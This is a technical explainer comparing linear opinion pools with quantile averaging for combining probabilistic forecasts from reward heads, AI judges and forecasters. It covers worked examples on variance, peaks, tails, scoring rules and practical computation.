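# Averaging quantiles or mixing probabilities: how to pool uncertain AI judgments

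## The two ways of pooling and the terms they need

Pooling means merging several estimates of one quantity into a single estimate. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the pooling of single numbers back to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the real weight. They conclude from more than fifty years of research that combined forecasts are on average substantially more accurate than the forecasts that go into them, and that an equally weighted average is hard to beat.

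Instead of a single number, however, many sources give a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible value is. "Take the average" is then ambiguous, because one can average the probabilities or the values, and the two methods can produce very different distributions.

The problem arises in several kinds of AI system. A reward head is an output layer that estimates how good a language model's response is, for use in training. Instead of a single number, it can output a mean and a variance, or a set of quantiles. An AI judge is a language model that grades another system's output on a fixed scale, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores form a distribution. An AI forecaster gives a probability for a yes-or-no event or, for a numerical question, a few quantiles such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A *member* is any source in a pool, including a human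 expert.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging values

Suppose two members have given different distributions for the same quantity, and someone who has to act on them wants a single distribution. Each member's distribution has two equivalent forms. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, gives the probability that the quantity is at most x, for each value x. The quantile function, Q, gives the smallest value x at which F(x) reaches u, for each probability u between 0 and 1. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, F(1.28) is 0.90, so Q(0.90) is 1.28. On a graph with values on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, F and Q are the same curve read from different axes.

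The *linear pool* is the weighted average of the members' CDFs:

F_pool(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

The weights w are nonnegative and sum to one. The members' densities average in the same way, so the linear pool is a mixture. It is the distribution of a value drawn by picking a member at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then sampling from that member's distribution.

The *quantile average*, also called Vincentization, is the distribution whose quantile function is the weighted average of the members' quantile functions:

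Q_avg(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + w₂Q₂(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the two methods as averaging in different directions. The linear pool averages vertically. For each value, it averages the members' probabilities that the outcome is at or below that value. The quantile average works horizontally. For each probability, it averages the values at which the members' curves reach that probability.

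Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, point out that horizontal averaging breaks down where a member's CDF is flat, because a range of values then shares one probability and it is unclear which value should enter the average. They assume that every CDF is strictly increasing. The definition of Q, which *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) also uses, instead takes the smallest such value by convention. This convention matters when a judge can only give whole-number scores, because the CDF is then flat between scores.

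### A running example

Suppose member A reports a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and member B reports one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Each distribution is fairly narrow, and their means are four standard deviations apart. Each member gets a weight of one half.

The linear pool averages in the vertical direction. A puts probability 0.5 on values of 0 or less, and B puts almost nothing there, so the pool gives 0.25. Repeating this at every value produces a distribution with two peaks, one at each member's mean, and a dip at 2. Howerton and colleagues give a general formula for the pool's variance, which is the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. Here that is 1 + 4 = 5. The 1 comes from *within-member spread*, the uncertainty each member states about its own answer, and the 4 comes from *between-member spread*, the differences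 between the members' central answers.

In the horizontal direction, A's 90% quantile is 1.28 and B's is 5.28, so the quantile average has its 90% quantile at 3.28. Any quantile of a normal distribution equals the mean plus the standard deviation times a number that depends only on the level u, so averaging the quantiles amounts to averaging the means and standard deviations. The result is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the same curve as either member's, moved to the midpoint. The same reasoning applies to any *location-scale family*, a set of distributions that differ only by a shift and a stretch. Genest (1992), in *Vincentization Revisited*, showed that among rules that build each pooled quantile from the members' quantiles at the same level, quantile averaging is the only one that keeps the family's shape.

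| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 5 | 1 |
| Peaks | 2 | 1 |
| Central 80% interval | −0.84 to 4.84 | 0.72 to 3.28 |
| Probability of a value within 1 of the mean | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Probability of a value above 4 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The two rules give the same mean in general, not only in this example, as long as they use the same weights and every member has a mean (a few very heavy-tailed distributions have none). *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) established this, and also that the quantile average has the lower variance. The mean of any distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels u from 0 to 1, so averaging the members' quantile functions also averages their means. The mean of a mixture is also the weighted average of the members' means, because a draw from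 the mixture comes from each member with a chance equal to that member's weight. Both means therefore equal w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ, where wᵢ is member i's weight and μᵢ is its mean.

The two pools can have different medians, although their medians agree in the running example because it is symmetric. Fakoor and colleagues plot another pair of normal members, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. With equal weights, both pools have mean 2. The quantile average also has median 2, but the linear pool's median is about 1.67 because the narrower member's half of the probability is concentrated around 1.

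So the choice of rule matters only when a decision uses more than the mean. A hospital planner who wants the expected number of patients can pool either way. But the rule matters a great deal if the planner wants the chance that patients will outnumber beds, a case Howerton and colleagues mention. If the limit in the running example is 4, the linear pool gives a risk of one in four and the quantile average gives about one in forty-four.

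### Origins

The linear pool began as a rule for group decisions. Taylor and Meng cite a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone for its other common name, the linear opinion pool. Stone considered a group whose members must make one decision together and agree on the value of each outcome but not on its probability. Under his rule, the group chooses weights, averages its members' densities with them, and makes the decision with the highest expected value under the averaged density.

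The quantile average goes back to an experiment on rats. Vincent (1912), in *The Function of the Vibrissae in the Behavior of the White Rat*, wanted a learning curve for animals running a maze. One rat might learn the maze in ten trials and another in forty, so averaging trial by trial mixes the quick rat's practised runs with the slow rat's mistakes, and the resulting curve resembles neither rat's. Vincent therefore divided each rat's record into the same number of consecutive groups. With ten groups, a rat with twenty trials had two in each group and a rat with forty had four. She averaged the trials within each group, then averaged the corresponding groups across rats. The procedure doesn't involve probability distributions, but later users took from it the idea of matching records by relative position.

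The psychologist Roger Ratcliff turned it into a formal method for distributions in 1979, chiefly for response times, and it kept Vincent's name. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* shows the appeal with five imaginary people whose error rates rise equally steeply as problems get harder, but start rising at different levels of difficulty. Averaging their error rates at each difficulty gives a curve much shallower than any of the five, while averaging the difficulties at each error rate gives exactly the middle person's curve. The article also warns that the advantage may be largely illusory in practice, since averaged quantiles give no better estimates of psychological model parameters than more ordinary methods do.

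Psychologists wanted to describe a typical individual, whereas someone pooling forecasts wants a good forecast, and a rule that serves the first purpose may not serve the second. Lichtendahl and colleagues directly compared the two ways of pooling forecasts, using mathematics and data from professional economic forecasters.

### Judging a distribution against the outcome

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a member gives 80% intervals for a hundred quantities, about eighty of the outcomes should fall inside. Testing calibration takes a series of forecasts, because a single outcome provides little evidence about it. *Sharpness* is how narrow a distribution is, regardless of the outcome. In the running example, the 80% interval is 2.6 wide for the quantile average and 5.7 wide for the linear pool.

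Fakoor and colleagues stress that sharpness is worth having only if it does not worsen calibration, and which pool is better calibrated depends on how outcomes are distributed. Suppose that outcomes in cases like the running example scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The quantile average's 80% interval then contains 80% of them, while the linear pool's contains more than 99% and is therefore far too wide. Now suppose instead that one member is right each time, A in half the cases and B in the other half. The linear pool's interval then contains 80% of outcomes, and the quantile average's contains only 24%.

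Two scores reward both qualities at once, and for both of them lower is better. *Pinball loss* grades a single quantile. For a forecast q of the quantile at level u, and an outcome y, it is

u × (y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − u) × (q − y) if y is below q.

With a 90% quantile of 3.28, an outcome of 5.28 incurs a penalty of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while an outcome of 1.28, equally far below, incurs 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. This asymmetry gives a forecaster reason to report the true quantile. Raising the reported quantile q slightly reduces the penalty by u per unit if the outcome is above q and increases it by 1 − u per unit if the outcome is below. The expected reduction and increase are equal when the outcome has probability u of falling below q.

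The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) grades the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − S(x))² dx

Here S is the outcome's step function, which is 0 below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. It is the CDF that a forecaster who already knew the outcome would give. When a forecast puts all its probability on one value, CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of exactly 3 scores 2 if the outcome is 5. In the running example, if the outcome is 2, the quantile average scores 0.23 and the linear pool scores 0.73. If the outcome is 4, the quantile average scores 1.45 and the linear pool scores 1.12, so the order reverses.

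CRPS equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels u; Fakoor and colleagues give a full proof. Forecasting projects that collect only a few quantiles can therefore approximate CRPS by adding up the pinball losses at those levels. That sum is, up to a constant factor, the *weighted interval score*, a common measure in epidemic forecasting.

CRPS can favour a distribution that is too narrow over one that is too wide. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) compares it with the logarithmic loss, which is minus the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. When the forecast and the truth are both normal and the mean is correct, CRPS favours a forecast with half the true variance over one with double, and the logarithmic loss favours the reverse. The same pattern appears in data from the Covid-19 Forecast Hub,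 a collection of epidemic forecasts from many teams. The choice of score can therefore decide whether a wide pool or a narrow one ranks higher, at least when their scores are close. The difference in CRPS is small. With a true standard deviation of 1, the expected score is 0.578 for half the variance and 0.584 for double, against 0.564 for the correct forecast.

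## Computing both pools from samples, quantiles and score probabilities

When members report quantiles, the quantile average is easy to compute and the linear pool is awkward. The reverse is more or less true when they report probabilities for fixed scores. The report format can also determine which pool is used without anyone noticing. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, present a software package whose simplest function averages whatever numbers the members submitted, so the result is a quantile average if they submitted quantiles and a linear pool if they submitted probabilities.

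### Samples

Suppose two members each give four equally likely draws. The first gives 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the second gives 5, 7, 8 and 12. The linear pool merges the lists into 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12. The quantile average sorts each list and averages them rank by rank. The smallest draws from each member, 1 and 5, average to 3, and the remaining ranks give 4.5, 5.5 and 9. Both results have mean 5.5, but the variance is 11.25 for the merged list and about 4.9 for the rank averages.

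The sorting matters because draws normally come in random order, and averaging them in that order lets high draws from one member cancel low draws from the other. The expected variance in this example is then only 2.5, which is too small for either pool.

If the merged lists have different lengths, the longer ones get too much weight. With 100 draws from one member and 400 from another, the second gets 80% of the weight. Giving each draw its member's weight divided by the length of that member's list corrects this. For the quantile average, one reads every list at the same set of levels. Howerton and colleagues reduced each model's 100,000 simulated epidemics to 999 equally spaced quantiles before computing either pool.

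Sometimes a draw is a whole path, such as the number of hospital admissions in each of the next four weeks. Merging keeps every path intact. Averaging by rank treats each week separately. Because a path that ranks high in week one may rank low in week three, the result is a distribution for each week but no paths across weeks. Merging is therefore the better choice for estimating the chance that admissions stay high for a month.

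When members report a full distribution instead of draws, you can sample from the linear pool by picking a member at random according to the weights, then drawing from its distribution. You can sample from the quantile average by drawing one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and taking the weighted average of the members' u-quantiles. All members must share the same u, because using a fresh u for each one repeats the mistake of averaging unsorted draws. The values of u can also be evenly spaced instead of random. In *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, Schulz and Lerch (2022) pooled neural networks that forecast wind gusts. They used 1,000 random draws for the linear pool but only 100 evenly spaced quantiles for the quantile average, since evenly spaced quantiles need fewer points for the same accuracy.

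When the members' distributions are normal, the quantile average can be computed without sampling, because its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members' means and standard deviations. If a reward head outputs a variance, its square root goes into the average. For example, variances of 1 and 9 give standard deviations of 1 and 3, which average to 2, so the pooled variance is 4, whereas averaging the variances directly would give 5.

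### Fixed quantiles

When members report quantiles at the same few levels, computing the quantile average requires only arithmetic, as it did for the 90% quantiles in the running example.

The linear pool needs every member's probability at the same value, and the reported quantiles don't give it. Suppose A and B report only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The value 4.5 falls between B's median of 4 and its 90th percentile of 5.28, so B's probability there is between 0.5 and 0.9, and A's is above 0.9. Computing the pool therefore means estimating each member's CDF from its quantiles, averaging the CDFs, and reading the pooled quantiles off the result. Estimating the CDFs requires a rule for filling in between the reported quantiles and an assumption about what lies beyond the outermost ones.

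The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected projections of cases, hospitalizations and deaths from four to nine models per round, made simple choices. According to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, each team submitted 23 quantiles, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. The hub drew straight lines between them, and set each CDF to 0 below the 1st percentile and to 1 above the 99th. (Its main ensemble also dropped the highest and lowest probability at each value, a variant that Shandross and colleagues report as the best performer for longer-term Covid-19 predictions.)

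This cut-off moves the top 1% of each member's probability onto its 99th percentile and the bottom 1% onto its 1st percentile. If the members of the running example had reported the hub's 23 quantiles, the pool would give no chance to values above 6.33, B's 99th percentile, while the true pool gives them a chance of one in 200. With four to nine equally weighted members and no trimming, the pool's 99.9th percentile is always the highest 99th percentile that any member submitted. The cut-off also lowers the pool's mean when the members have long upper tails, as epidemic forecasts often do, so the two pools' means can then differ slightly.

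The alternative is to extend the tails. The package *distfromq*, which Shandross and colleagues use, fits a smooth increasing curve through the reported quantiles and attaches a tail from a family that the user picks: normal, lognormal or Cauchy (a distribution with very heavy tails). Two quantiles determine each tail. If q₁ and q₂ are the two outermost quantiles on one side, and z₁ and z₂ are the standard quantiles of the chosen family at the same levels, then

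scale = (q₂ − q₁) / (z₂ − z₁) and location = q₁ − scale × z₁.

The choice of tail matters more at more extreme quantiles. For the running example with 23 quantiles, the linear pool's 99th percentile is about 6.1 whether one uses the hub's cut-off, normal tails or Cauchy tails. Its 99.9th percentile is 6.33 with the cut-off, 6.88 with normal tails (the right answer here) and 10.4 with Cauchy tails. Shandross and colleagues likewise find that the choice of family usually affects only the outer edges of the pool. But if a member reports only the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the assumed tails cover a fifth of the probability. A normal tail fitted to B's 50th and 90th percentiles puts B's 99th percentile at 6.3, while a Cauchy tail puts it at 17.3. With so few quantiles, a linear pool shouldn't be used for decisions about rare events unless there is independent reason to trust the assumed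 tail.

A normal tail can put some probability on negative counts, which a lognormal tail avoids. If a member gives the same value at several levels, *distfromq* puts a lump of probability on that value. For example, if a member's quantiles at levels 0.3 to 0.7 are all 3, the probability of exactly 3 is 40%. That is right for a quantity that often takes one exact value, such as zero deaths in a small state, but wrong if the member merely rounded.

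### Score labels and bins

Suppose two AI judges grade on a scale of 1 to 5. Judge A gives 60% probability to a score of 2 and 40% to 3, and judge B gives 30% to 4 and 70% to 5. The linear pool with equal weights averages the probabilities score by score, which gives 30% to 2, 20% to 3, 15% to 4 and 35% to 5.

For the quantile average, mark every member's cumulative probabilities on the line from 0 to 1. Here A's score changes at 0.6 and B's at 0.3, so the marks cut the line into three segments. Within a segment each judge's score is constant, and one averages those scores:

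| Range of u | A's score | B's score | Average | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 40% |

Both pools have mean 3.55. But the quantile average puts 30% probability on 3.5, a score neither judge could award, and none on 2 or 5, the judges' most likely scores. If a later step needs whole scores, splitting the 30% equally between 3 and 4 preserves the mean.

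Schulz and Lerch describe the same effect for forecasts that divide a continuous range into bins. If all members use the same bins, the linear pool keeps them. The quantile average has a bin edge at every cumulative probability where any member has one, so its bins are finer. They consider this an advantage because it smooths out bins that were too coarse. That seems right for wind speed. For a grading scale, it depends on whether a grade of 3.5 means anything. For labels with no order, such as kinds of policy violation, the quantile average doesn't exist.

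### A common scale and zero point

Both pools make sense only if the members' numbers mean the same thing. This is hard to ensure for reward heads because of how developers train them. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because this probability depends only on the difference between rewards, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes no predicted preference, and the constant can differ between prompts. A single reward therefore has no absolute meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

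If the rewards from two models in an ensemble are offset by different constants, their minimum or median is meaningless. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) therefore adds a small multiple of (r(a) + r(b))² to the training loss for each pair of responses, which pulls the sum of the two rewards towards zero.

An arbitrary constant in one member's scores distorts the linear pool more than the quantile average. Suppose members A and B in the running example are two reward heads that differ only because B's zero point is 4 units off. In the linear pool, this offset becomes between-member spread and raises the variance from 1 to 5. The quantile average only shifts by 2, and because the shift is the same for every response to the prompt, comparisons between those responses don't change.

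AI judges may score on different scales, such as 1 to 5 and 0 to 100. Stretching one range onto the other is easy but assumes that judges use both ranges in the same way, and Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the effect of the score range varies between judges and datasets. Another option is to have all judges score a shared set of examples, then subtract each judge's average from its scores and divide by its standard deviation. This removes differences in leniency as well as units, which discards useful information if the stricter judge was right.

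The quantile average depends on the scale used, even when all members use the same one. If two members' 90th percentiles are 10 and 1,000, their average is 505, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100. The linear pool gives the same distribution either way, because taking logarithms doesn't change the probability of falling below a given point. For quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, one should therefore choose the scale before computing a quantile average.

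### Crossing quantiles

A model that estimates each quantile separately may produce a 10th percentile above its median. Suppose a member reports 4, 3 and 8 for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. No distribution has those quantiles, so the list needs repair before pooling. Sorting gives 3, 4, 8. Isotonic projection, which finds the nondecreasing list closest in squared distance, gives 3.5, 3.5, 8.

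Fakoor and colleagues prove that neither repair can increase the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome, so there is no reason to leave quantiles crossed. In this example, sorting reduces the total by 0.4 for every possible outcome, which is the gap between the levels (0.5 − 0.1) times the gap between the swapped values (4 − 3). Sorting is the safer repair before a linear pool, because *distfromq* would treat the tie at 3.5 as a 40% chance of exactly 3.5.

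### Reading a distribution out of a language model

A language model doesn't come with a CDF, so one has to be built from its outputs. For a judge that answers with a single label, the simplest source is the model's probabilities for the next token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that express it, such as "Yes" and "yes", divided by the total for all allowed labels. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses this formula for yes-or-no verdicts, and notes that one commercial provider reveals only the 20 most likely tokens, so some of the probability may be hidden. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges often have sharper score distributions after they reason in writing, so a prompt that asks for written reasoning often reduces the within-member spread in either pool.

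Numbers are harder, since most take several tokens. One can ask the question many times and collect the answers, or ask the model once to write down a distribution. The two methods can disagree badly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked for a travel destination 300 times and got two different places, whereas a single request for a distribution produced 35. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the real distribution of human answers when they stated it than when they were sampled repeatedly, though models trained specially on behavioural data did better with sampling. Both studies concern how answers vary across people, so they are weak evidence about how well a model can state its own uncertainty over one unknown number.

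A third method uses the model's internal state instead of its answers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, series of numbers to continue. They trained probes, small neural networks that take the model's internal activations as input, to predict what repeated sampling of the model would produce. One set of probes estimated the mean, the median and the model's most likely continuation. Another set, trained with pinball loss, estimated seven quantiles from 2.5% to 97.5%. Because the numbers varied so much in size, each probe first estimated the order of magnitude and then the value within it.

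On artificial series, the quantile probes were accurate. Their 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's own samples, and their 50% intervals between 48% and 53%. The probe's estimate of the mean, which takes a single pass through the model, predicted the next number about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples. The probes were less accurate on real data. Those trained on a mixture of real datasets had 90% intervals that contained 88.5% of the samples, but this fell to 82% on datasets left out of the training, and to 68% for probes trained only on artificial series.

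These percentages measure agreement with the model's samples, not with actual outcomes. A perfect probe on an overconfident model would return overconfident quantiles, and the error would pass into the pooled forecast. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which outside users don't have for most commercial models. Each new model needs its own probe, trained on samples from that model. For someone who runs an open model on thousands of similar questions, the reduction in sampling could justify training a probe. The seven quantiles can go straight into a quantile average, but a linear pool would still need an assumption about the outer 2.5% on each side.

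## What each rule does to spread, peaks and tails

Most differences between the two pools follow from how one draws a value from each. A draw from the linear pool comes from a single member's distribution, so it is a value that is possible under that distribution. To draw from the quantile average, one picks a quantile level at random and averages all the members' values at that level.

### Spread

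Write μᵢ and σᵢ for member i's mean and standard deviation, μ for the pooled mean, and Σ for a sum over members. The variance of a draw X is the mean of X² minus μ². In the linear pool, X comes from member i with probability wᵢ, and the mean of X² is then σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging over the members and subtracting μ² gives the formula used earlier for the running example:

Var(linear pool) = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

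For two equally weighted members, the second term is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4, so it grows with the square of the distance between their means. Moving B's mean from 4 to 10 in the running example raises the pool's variance from 5 to 26.

The quantile average's variance stays at 1 however far B moves. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains this by treating the quantile average as an average of perfectly rank-correlated variables. Because all members share the same u, they are all at their 90th percentiles together, or all at their 10th. The variance of such an average is

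Var(quantile average) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

where ρᵢⱼ is the ordinary correlation between the members' quantiles Qᵢ(u) and Qⱼ(u) as u varies. The means don't appear in this formula, and adding a constant to all of one member's values changes neither its standard deviation nor its correlations. Between-member spread therefore has no effect on the result.

No correlation exceeds 1, so the double sum is at most (Σ wᵢσᵢ)², the square of the average standard deviation. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Together with the formula for the linear pool, this gives a chain of inequalities:

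Var(quantile average) ≤ (Σ wᵢσᵢ)² ≤ Σ wᵢσᵢ² ≤ Var(linear pool)

From left to right, the first step is an equality when all members belong to one location-scale family, the second when all have the same standard deviation, and the third when all have the same mean. The two pools therefore have the same variance only if all members with nonzero weight have identical distributions. In the running example, the members differ only in their means, so the whole gap between 1 and 5 comes from the third step.

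Differences in shape also reduce the quantile average's variance, though usually by less. Cooke's example pairs a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with its tenth power. The two have a perfect rank correlation, but their ordinary correlation is only 0.66. When both are rescaled to a variance of 1, their quantile average has a variance of 0.83.

The same ordering holds for the expected value of any convex loss, meaning one whose graph never bends downward, such as squared error or the number of patients above a hospital's capacity. At each level u, the loss at the averaged quantile is at most the average of the losses at the members' quantiles. Averaging over all levels shows that the expected loss under the quantile average is at most the members' average expected loss, which equals the expected loss under the linear pool. If capacity is 4 in the running example, the expected excess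 is 0.20 under the linear pool and 0.008 under the quantile average.

The chance of exceeding a limit is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit and then stays flat. This function isn't convex, so either pool can give the higher risk. With a limit of 1, the linear pool gives 58% and the quantile average 84%, because A expects values around 0 and the linear pool leaves half of the probability there.

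Nor does a lower variance guarantee narrower intervals. Suppose two equally weighted normal members both have mean 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 9:

| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 41 | 25 |
| Width of central 50% interval | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Width of central 90% interval | 23.1 | 16.4 |

The linear pool has a narrow peak from the confident member and long tails from the unsure one. The quantile average is a normal distribution with standard deviation 5, which is wider in the middle than the confident member and has shorter tails than the unsure one. Calling the quantile average simply the sharper of the two pools is therefore misleading when members agree on the centre but differ greatly in confidence.

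### Shape and peaks

Averaging the quantiles of distributions from one location-scale family gives another member of that family, as the running example showed for normal distributions. Fakoor and colleagues cite a 1980 result that quantile averaging always preserves only location-scale families. They regard preserving the family as a benefit when there is good reason to believe in it, and a drawback when it is only a convenient assumption. For a reward head that outputs a mean and a variance, the normal distribution is often only a convenient assumption, since the designer may have chosen it because it is easy to train. Averaging the quantiles of ten such heads gives another normal distribution, even if their means fall into two distant groups.

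The linear pool can show such groups as separate peaks. For two equally weighted normal members with the same standard deviation σ, it has two peaks if and only if their means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins give a simple proof in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*. Part of the argument follows from the shape of a normal density, which curves downward within one standard deviation of its mean and upward beyond that. If the means are more than 2σ apart, both densities curve upward at the midpoint between them, so their average has a dip there. If the means are closer, both densities curve downward at the midpoint, so it is a peak.

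Just above the threshold, the dip is shallow. With means 2.5 standard deviations apart, the density at the midpoint is only 13% lower than at the peaks, a dip that could easily be missed in a histogram of a few hundred draws. In the running example, the means are 4 standard deviations apart, and the density at the midpoint is about a quarter of the density at the peaks.

Unequal weights make a linear pool less likely to have two peaks. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* gives the exact range of weights that produces them. If two normal members have equal standard deviations and their means are 2.5 standard deviations apart, each member needs a weight between about 38% and 62%. At a distance of 4, each needs only more than about 1.3%. If the standard deviations are instead 1 and 2, no weights produce two peaks unless the means are at least about 2.44 apart. A linear pool with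 one peak is therefore weak evidence that the members agree.

A mixture of k normal forecasts of a single quantity has at most k peaks, but it can have more when the forecasts cover several quantities jointly. *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (2017) gives an example in which a mixture of two normal forecasts of two quantities has three peaks, one near each mean and a third away from both.

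The peaks of a quantile average depend on how its density relates to the members' densities. The slope of a quantile function at level u is one divided by the density at that quantile, because values are far apart where probability is thin. Averaging quantile functions averages their slopes, so

1 / f_avg(Q_avg(u)) = Σ wᵢ / fᵢ(Qᵢ(u))

where f denotes a density. Cooke describes this as a harmonic mean: the pool's density at its u-quantile is the weighted harmonic mean of the members' densities at their own u-quantiles. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number in the set. For 0.01 and 0.99 it is about 0.02, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 9, the members' densities at their medians are 0.40 and 0.044, and the pool's is 0.08. This is why the unsure member has so much influence on the middle of the quantile average.

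This formula uses the members' densities at matching quantiles, not at the same value. In the running example, the quantile average peaks at its median, 2, with a density of 0.40, because both members have a density of 0.40 at their own medians. At 2, both members have a density of only 0.05.

Cooke also writes that harmonic averaging concentrates probability where experts agree, even more than geometric averaging does. Geometric averaging gives the log pool, the normalized weighted geometric mean of the members' densities at each value. Cooke's claim holds in his illustration but not in general. For the members with standard deviations 1 and 9, the log pool has a standard deviation of 1.4, far below the quantile average's 5. In the running example, the log pool and the quantile average are identical.

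The harmonic-mean formula also shows that a quantile average of log-concave members has only one peak, however far apart they are. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward, and many common densities are, including the normal, logistic, uniform and exponential. For such a density, f(Q(u)) is a concave function of u, because its derivative is the slope of log f at Q(u), which never rises as u increases. The slope of the quantile function, 1/f(Q(u)), is therefore convex. The quantile average peaks at the levels where the average of its members' slopes is locally smallest. That average is also convex, so it can't have two separate low points.

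The quantile average can have several peaks if the members do. Suppose member C puts half its probability in a narrow cluster around 0 and half in another around 10, while member D's two clusters are around 2 and 12. Quantile averaging combines the two lower halves and the two upper halves, so the result has peaks near 1 and 11. The linear pool has four peaks if the clusters are narrow enough.

Quantile averaging pairs each cluster with its counterpart only if the two cover the same range of levels. Suppose instead that C and D agree that the answer is near 0 or near 10, but C gives each possibility 50% while D gives 20% to 0 and 80% to 10. Between levels 0.2 and 0.5, C's quantiles are near 0 and D's are near 10, so the quantile average puts 30% of its probability around 5, a value both members had ruled out. The linear pool gives 35% to the cluster at 0 and 65% to the one at 10. For questions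 with a few distinct possible outcomes, such as whether a project will finish before or after a long winter closure, the linear pool describes the members' beliefs better.

### Tails

In the running example, A gives a 16% chance to values below −1, and B gives them almost none. The linear pool gives them 7.9%, half of A's figure. The quantile average gives them 0.13%, about one-sixtieth as much, because −1 is three standard deviations below its mean. The 5% quantiles are about −1.28 for the linear pool and 0.36 for the quantile average.

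The probability that the linear pool assigns to an extreme value is the weighted average of the members' probabilities, so it is never less than any one member's probability times that member's weight. With ten equally weighted members, the pooled probability of a disaster is at least a tenth of what any one member assigns, even if the other nine assign it zero.

The quantile average has no such floor. Suppose one member, with weight w, has a much heavier upper tail than the others. Far out in the tail, the other members' quantiles are negligible beside that member's, so the average reaches x only where that member's quantile reaches about x/w. Hence

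P(linear pool > x) ≈ w × P(member > x)

P(quantile average > x) ≈ P(member > x/w)

The approximation for the quantile average is exact if all the other members put all their probability on zero. The faster the member's tail falls between x and x/w, the less of it remains in the average.

A power-law tail falls slowly. For large x, the member's chance of exceeding x is about c × x⁻ᵃ, where c is a constant and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. Replacing x with x/w gives

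P(quantile average > x) ≈ c × (x/w)⁻ᵃ = wᵃ × c × x⁻ᵃ

The quantile average has a power-law tail with the same exponent as the member's, but it keeps a share wᵃ of that tail, whereas the linear pool keeps a share w.

| Member's weight | Linear pool | Quantile average, a = 1.5 | Quantile average, a = 2 | Quantile average, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 35% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1/5 | 20% | 8.9% | 4% | 0.8% |
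| 1/10 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% |

The member has a finite mean only if the exponent exceeds 1, so the quantile average keeps the smaller share whenever the mean exists. At an exponent of 1, as for the Cauchy distribution, the shares are equal.

If several members have power-law tails with the same exponent a but possibly different constants cᵢ, the pooled constant is Σ wᵢcᵢ for the linear pool and (Σ wᵢcᵢ^(1/a))ᵃ for the quantile average. The two are equal when all the constants are equal. Quantile averaging therefore shrinks a heavy tail little when all members share it, and much more when only one member has it.

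Quantile averaging reduces tail probabilities more when the tails are lighter. Suppose two members have equal weight, one with an exponential tail and the other certain of zero. The quantile average's chance of exceeding x is then the first member's chance of exceeding 2x, which is the square of its chance of exceeding x. A risk that the first member puts at one in a thousand becomes one in a million in the quantile average, but one in two thousand in the linear pool. For two equally weighted normal members with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 9, the chance of exceeding 27 is about one in 1,500 under the linear pool and one in 30 million under the quantile average.

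Fakoor and colleagues prove a general version for two members, one with a heavier tail than the other. Far out in the tail, the linear pool's density stays proportional to the heavier-tailed member's. If that member's density is log-concave, the quantile average's density becomes vanishingly small in comparison.

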